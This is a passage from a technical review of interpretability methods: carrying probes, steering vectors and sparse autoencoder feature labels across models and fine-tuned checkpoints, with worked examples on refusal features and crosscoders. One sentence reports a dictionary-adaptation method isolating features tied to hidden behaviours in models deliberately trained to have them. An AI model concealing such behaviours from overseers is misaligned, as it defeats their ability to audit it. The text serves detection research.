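In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted affine maps on neutral text and transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment in chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used separate rules for probes and steering vectors. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if the receiving model's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, the transferred one would have about 0.82 to 0.86. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons,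 though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

For steering with single words, a rotation works nearly as well as a less constrained linear map. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed for each word the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps between models from different families on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. Because the maps are fitted on paired words rather than passages of text, this method is close to using a shared vocabulary as the targets of connectivity hyperalignment.

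### How much paired data each map needs

A rotation has about half as many free parameters as an affine map, but this helps only once there are enough pairs for a unique fit. Suppose the true map is a rotation and each coordinate of the target has independent noise with variance σ². On new data, a fit with p free parameters and n pairs adds about σ²p/n to the squared error, provided n is much larger than the number of dimensions. With 5,120 pairs in 512 dimensions, this is about 51σ² for the affine map and 26σ² for the rotation, or 10% and 5% of the 512σ² of noise that no map can remove. With 100 times as many pairs, both additions become negligible. If the true map also stretches the space, the rotation has an error that more pairs cannot reduce.

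When text is scarce, one can also restrict an affine map by mapping only each model's main principal components and penalizing large weights. *PRISM* (2026) does this to carry intervention directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. With 50 components per model, the map has 2,500 weights, but it loses anything outside those components.

A linear map between two models may not exist, however much text is available to fit it. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1.55 million pairs of tokens, and tested whether the second model could generate answers from the first model's mapped activations. This worked only near the top layers. Sadeghi and Becker's probes, however, transferred between model families from a layer less than halfway up, presumably because a probe needs only one direction to be mapped correctly,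 while generating text needs nearly all of them.

### How a map can supply what a model lacks

Suppose a developer fits an affine map from a base model to its chat version, which has learned to refuse harmful requests. The base model has a direction h that recognises such requests, with y·h equal to 1 for harmful ones and 0 for the rest, but it doesn't refuse them. Refusal in the chat model adds a vector r to the activation. The map

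y → y + (y·h)r

then fits perfectly. It leaves activations for harmless requests alone and adds r for harmful ones. A refusal probe from the chat model will now work on the base model's mapped activations, and inserting the map into the base model may even make it refuse. But the base model contains only h. The link from harmfulness to refusal is in the map.

A rotation can't copy a signal into a second direction and keep the original at full strength, because that would change the activation's length. It could still map h to r, so restricting the map to rotations only reduces the problem.

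The risk is greater if the map is nonlinear or learns from the same examples as the intervention. According to Bello and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) transferred safety interventions mainly with a nonlinear autoencoder trained on the data that had produced the steering vectors. A successful transfer could therefore mean either that the models share the relevant structure or that the autoencoder learned it from the examples. The paper's results for affine maps were mixed or negative.

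How the map is trained also matters. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared two ways of training affine maps between layers of image classifiers. Direct matching, which Chen and colleagues use, trains the map to make its output resemble the receiving layer's own activations. Task loss matching only requires the combined network to classify images correctly. As a basic check, Balogh and Jelasity measured whether each layer of a network came out as most similar to itself. It always did with direct matching, but with task loss matching it did so 64% of the time in one design and 24% in the other.

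Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to maps that produce activations unlike any the receiving layer normally gets but that happen to lead to the right answer. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had suspected the same in *Model Stitching*, after they fed a late layer's activations into a much earlier layer of another network and still got high accuracy.

### Controls

Several checks can show whether the source model or the map deserves the credit for a successful transfer.

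| Change to the experiment | What it means if the transfer still works |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the pairs before fitting | The map doesn't depend on matching content |
| Steer with a random direction of the same length | Any disturbance has the same effect |
| Replace the source model with an untrained one | The map learned the task itself |
| Fit on text that has nothing to do with the concept | The map is unlikely to have learned the concept from its training examples |
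| Allow only a rotation | The result doesn't depend on stretching or copying |

Murphy and Brostow included the first two. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends using an untrained network to measure unwanted learning, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) used one for comparison. Shuffling alone would not reveal the problem with the refusal map, because it also removes the correlation that the map relies on. A better check for that map is to run the base model without it and see whether the model's own later layers respond to r.

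A control also has to match the real data in scale. Bello and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B are linearly related by predicting the smaller model's 16,384 decoder directions from the larger model's. They matched features by index number, although the numbering in two separately trained dictionaries is unrelated. The error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices, and they take this as strong evidence of a linear relation.

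If every decoder direction has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's matrix has a total squared length of 16,384. If the two models' directions are unrelated, the larger model's 3,584 coordinates can fit 3,584/16,384 of that by chance, which leaves an expected error of √(16,384 − 3,584) = 113. The measured error is therefore what one would expect from unrelated directions. The random matrices probably gave larger errors only because their entries were larger. Bello and colleagues' steering results don't depend on this test.

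## Does a matched feature keep its label?

A feature's label may not apply to its match in another checkpoint, because the two features can be alike in one respect and differ in another. Researchers compare them on four properties.

| Property | How to compare it |
|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine between the two decoder directions |
| Firing | Similarity of the two features' strengths on the same tokens |
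| Effect | Similarity of the changes in the model's output when each feature is removed |
| Label | How well the written description predicts which texts activate the feature |

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the first three mathematically and do not study written descriptions. When a developer reuses or rotates a dictionary, comparing directions is uninformative because the carried feature has its old direction by construction, so the cosine is always 1.

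### Same direction, wrong label

Suppose a base model's feature is labeled "legal contracts" and fires only on the 1% of tokens that come from contracts. Chat training then teaches the model to use the same direction when it declines a request in formal language, which accounts for another 4% of tokens. The decoder cosine between the two checkpoints is still 1, but the label now fits only a fifth of the tokens on which the feature fires.

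Comparing the strengths in the two models reveals the problem. Their product averages 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04 over all tokens, and their squares average 0.04 and 0.20, so the cosine between them is

0.04 / √(0.04 × 0.20) = 0.45.

On text without refusals, the cosine would be 1 and would not reveal the change. In a real case of this kind, Galichin and colleagues found base-model features that responded to harmful instructions only after chat training.

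Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can match perfectly in direction and not at all in firing, or the reverse, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the activations all lie along one direction, one feature can represent the weak ones and another the strong ones, so the two features have the same direction but never fire together. If the activations always have equal components along two perpendicular directions, a feature for each direction will fire identically.

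Matched features can also have different effects, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if only the second coordinate affects the later layers, removing one feature has the opposite effect on the output from removing the other.

### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. For each setting, Li trained five dictionaries on the same layer from different random seeds and matched their features one to one by decoder cosine. Li then removed a feature's contribution at that layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Removing the matched feature gave a second change. A pair passed if

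‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖² ≤ 0.25,

with both squared lengths summed over held-out images.

| Network and layer | Features per dictionary | Matched pairs that passed | Pairs with random directions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 0 of 3,200 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 0 of 3,200 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 0 of 3,200 |

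The random-direction control used dictionaries whose decoders stayed at their starting values. When Li instead shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also tested pairs with identical decoder directions, whose cosines were all exactly 1, but reassigned the encoders so that the features fired on different tokens. None of those pairs passed either.

A cheaper comparison stops at the layer where the dictionary was trained. If c is the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the two features' strengths, and r the ratio of their overall sizes, then the relative error at that layer is

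1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With equal sizes, the error is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.875. Two features with c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9 miss this threshold because their product is 0.81, though both values look high. In the contracts example, c is 1, ρ is 0.45 and r is √5, so the error is 4. By the same formula, the average firing correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 between McCann's rotated Pythia runs would be far too low.

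Predicting the full test's result from this error took about 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2's layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. The prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. One pair agreed at the layer but differed at the output on three separate sets of images, so the full test remains useful where an intervention matters.

Li also checked whether matched features kept their names, using the object categories in an annotated image collection, but more than nine in ten features fitted no category. In the setting with the most named features, the two features shared a name in all 165 named pairs that passed and in 17 of the 18 that failed. A broad name can evidently carry over when the effect doesn't, though these numbers are too small to estimate how often.

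### One feature spread over several

A yes-or-no match can mislead when one dictionary splits a concept among several features. Suvorikova and colleagues instead calculate how much of each feature corresponds to each feature in the other dictionary. They give every feature a weight proportional to its average squared strength, then distribute that weight over the other dictionary's features so that the total difference in how paired features fire is as small as possible. A small penalty keeps the distribution from being too concentrated.

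In one comparison on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, 98.75% of one feature's weight went to a single counterpart, but that weight made up only 54.76% of the counterpart's total. Both features responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my", so they would probably get similar labels, but a label that fits the first feature fully may describe only about half of what the counterpart does. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that these fractions don't establish that two features mean the same thing.

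Features that contribute little to the activations matched worst. In larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the features that supplied half of the total weight accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch, while those that supplied only the last 10% accounted for 28% to 40%. A label for a rare behaviour is therefore more likely to need checking than one for a common pattern.

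The result also depends on the text. For TinyStories-1M, dictionaries matched about 2.6% worse on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference wasn't reliable in the three larger models, where changes in how much features fired could offset changes in which features fired together.

### How much drift comes from retraining

Li's matches failed 30% to 88% of the time even though the network never changed. A similar problem affects researchers who train a new dictionary at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one so that the features keep their numbers. A feature may move between checkpoints because the model changed or because the dictionary had more training.

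*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a release of data and code for an anonymous paper, separates feature movement caused by retraining the dictionary from movement caused by changes in the model. The null step continues training the base model's dictionary with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement must come from retraining. If features have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with their old directions after fine-tuning and 0.81 after the null step, retraining alone accounts for 0.19 of the 0.20 drop from 1, or 95%.

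The measured share was about that large, at 95.1% for one common type of dictionary at layer 18 of a small model with 896 dimensions. It was presumably calculated in much the same way. It fell to 91.3% after a correction for features that never fire and so get no updates. The average could still hide a few features that fine-tuning really did move. A developer can find them by comparing each feature's movement with its movements in repeated null steps.

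Retraining can move features because a dictionary's directions may still be changing after its reconstruction has stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found this in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off by the twentieth pass through the data, but dictionaries from different seeds kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that dictionaries with limited training can appear to have converged even though their directions agree barely more than random ones would.

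The null step doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the fine-tuning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) provides baselines for this variation from four runs of supervised fine-tuning, four of preference training and six of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs also differed in length and reward, and only one of their 15 pairings matched in both. This makes the reinforcement learning baseline too wide, so a change that exceeds it is more credible, but one within it may still be real.

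In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features by their firing. They followed about 50 long-lived features in each model. By step 1,000 of 143,000, these features' firing already correlated strongly with their final firing, but their directions were nearly unrelated to their final directions. In the smaller model, putting the early directions into the final dictionary raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). Both retraining and a change of coordinates could have contributed to this result.

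These features might well keep their labels even though they would fail a comparison of directions. But Stecher and colleagues selected them for consistent firing, which guarantees some of the agreement. Some of the change in direction may also come from training the dictionaries separately or from rotation between checkpoints. Fitting a rotation first, and training several dictionaries at one checkpoint, would show how much of the change these account for.

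### Changes seen through a frozen dictionary

A developer can avoid the effects of retraining the dictionary by keeping it frozen. Chopra did this in the fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B described earlier, where the feature codes changed far more than the activations. To find which features had changed, Chopra took the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same tokens and found its main directions. Chopra then pushed the original activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off.

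At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the difference, depending on the task. The change at layer 22 was more spread out. Chopra looked up the existing labels of the most affected features and had a language model sort them into seven groups, such as code, reasoning and safety. Safety training affected early layers more than the other tasks did, and every task disturbed some features that seemed unrelated to it. But the labels describe the features before fine-tuning, so the label of a feature that has switched on or off in many places is in doubt.

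In other frozen dictionaries, too, reconstruction stays stable while the active features change. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed one dictionary through reinforcement learning. The overlap between the features active before and after training fell from 1.0 to 0.716, while the share of variance left unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. If the overlap is calculated token by token, about 27 of the 32 features active on each token would be the same before and after.

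*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that standard fine-tuning erased about 80% of the old dictionary's concepts. But the dictionary also failed to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations, doing worse than simply predicting their average, so many of those concepts may only have moved to other directions.

### Features that fine-tuning added

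No rotation or affine map of an old dictionary can provide a label for a concept that fine-tuning added. Good reconstruction doesn't rule out a missing concept, because old features can add up to a new direction. Suppose one feature means "apologies" and points along (1, 0), while another means "weapons" and points along (0, 1). If fine-tuning adds an unrelated concept along (0.71, 0.71), the dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly by activating both features. Their labels would then wrongly indicate that apologies and weapons are present.

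Crosscoders offer an alternative by learning one dictionary for both models. If y is the base model's activation and x the successor's for the same token, a crosscoder computes

f = σ(yE_Y + xE_X + a), ŷ = fD_Y + c_Y, x̂ = fD_X + c_X.

Each feature has a single strength but two decoder directions, one per model. The directions may differ in any way, so the method doesn't require fitting a rotation first. It still requires paired activations, as a Procrustes fit does.

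If a feature helps to reconstruct only the successor, its decoder vector for the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors to judge whether the feature is shared or specific to one model.

Like any newly trained dictionary, a crosscoder starts without the old labels. A developer could recover many of them by running the old dictionary and the crosscoder on the same tokens and correlating how strongly their features activate on the base model's text. Features with no good match would need new labels.

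*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to 32 checkpoints, fitting one dictionary to the weights that turn a model's final activation into token scores. A feature keeps its number even if its direction, its size and the vocabulary tokens it applies to change. The researchers chose this design because matching separately trained dictionaries is error-prone. The dictionary explained 81% to 92% of the variance in these weights across four models, but it covers only the last step of the computation.

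Another option is to fine-tune the old dictionary in stages. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes adapting a dictionary separately to the new training data and to the fine-tuned model to distinguish their effects. In models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, the method isolated features linked to those behaviours. Because it retrains the dictionary, it would benefit from a null-step control.

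### Features falsely marked as new

Minder and colleagues found that many features that a standard crosscoder marks as specific to a chat model are also present in the base model. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The usual training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, which for each feature is

f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction).

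This penalty creates two kinds of false novelty. The first occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose its strength f is 1 and it contributes 0.15 to the base activation. If the crosscoder gives its base direction a length of b, the cost of representing it there is

(0.15 − b)² + λb,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.4, the lowest cost is at b = 0, so the feature looks specific to the chat model. The base model's 0.15 remains in the reconstruction error.

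The second arises because the penalty is no lower for a shared feature than for two separate ones. One shared feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder can therefore represent a single concept as one feature lost from the base model and another gained by the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

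To detect both problems, they tested how much of a supposedly new feature they could find in the base model. For a feature with strengths f and chat direction d, they chose the multiplier β that minimised

Σ ‖βfd − target‖²,

summed over tokens. The target was first the base model's reconstruction error, which would contain a concept the penalty had suppressed. It was then the base model's reconstruction, which would contain a concept represented by other features. They divided each β by the corresponding value for the chat model. They counted a feature as specific to the chat model if the ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 supposedly new features failed.

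They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch. This puts no direct pressure on a weak direction to shrink to zero. It also favours sharing, because one shared feature uses fewer of the available places than two separate ones. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder marked as new passed both checks.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the new features affected the chat model's behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. With the standard crosscoder, ranking features by the lengths of their directions didn't identify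 the important ones.

Some of the new features responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences. Several concerned refusal but had different triggers. One fired on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another did the reverse. A developer who labelled both "refusal" would miss this difference.

Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires on different text. In the contracts example, formal refusals could get their own chat-specific feature even though the direction already existed. Comparing that feature's direction with those of the shared features would reveal the connection. The crosscoder also misses part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, its reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of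 the chat model's behaviour as its features did.

### Rescoring a carried label

Automated scoring can test a carried label directly on the successor:

1. Run the successor on text like that on which the developer will use the label, and record the feature's strengths.
2. Select some texts that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, and some that don't.
3. Give a language model the old label and the mixed texts, without the strengths, and have it predict which ones activate the feature.
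4. Compare its predictions with the recorded strengths.
5. Score the same label on the base model, to find out whether it was accurate to begin with.

On the successor, a sample of 50 texts that activate the contracts feature would contain about 10 contracts and 40 refusals. If the test also included 50 inactive texts, a scorer that followed the label perfectly would identify the 10 contracts and reject the inactive texts, for an accuracy of 60%. On the base model, it would score 100%. If the contracts activated the feature more strongly than the refusals did, testing only the strongest examples could miss the change.

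Minder and colleagues used this kind of score on their crosscoder features. In the standard crosscoder, the features most affected by the two false-novelty problems scored clearly lower than the others. In the BatchTopK version, both groups scored about the same. The labels they scored were new, however, and none of the studies described here rescored old labels after carrying them to a successor.

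The computation needed for scoring depends mainly on how much text the scorer reads. With 100 texts of 50 tokens for each feature, a dictionary of 16,384 features takes about 82 million tokens, not counting the instructions. A developer can reduce this by first comparing how each feature fires on the same tokens in both models, which needs no scorer. If only 1,000 features have changed noticeably, rescoring them takes about 5 million tokens. The text for this first comparison must include conversations and any rare behaviour of interest, or features like the one for contracts will seem unchanged.

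A label can get a high score for predicting when a feature fires even if training had little to do with the feature's direction or firing pattern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Such a label may be enough for a developer who only wants to find texts of a certain kind. Anyone who plans to change the model's behaviour through the feature should also remove the feature in the successor and check that the output changes as the label suggests.
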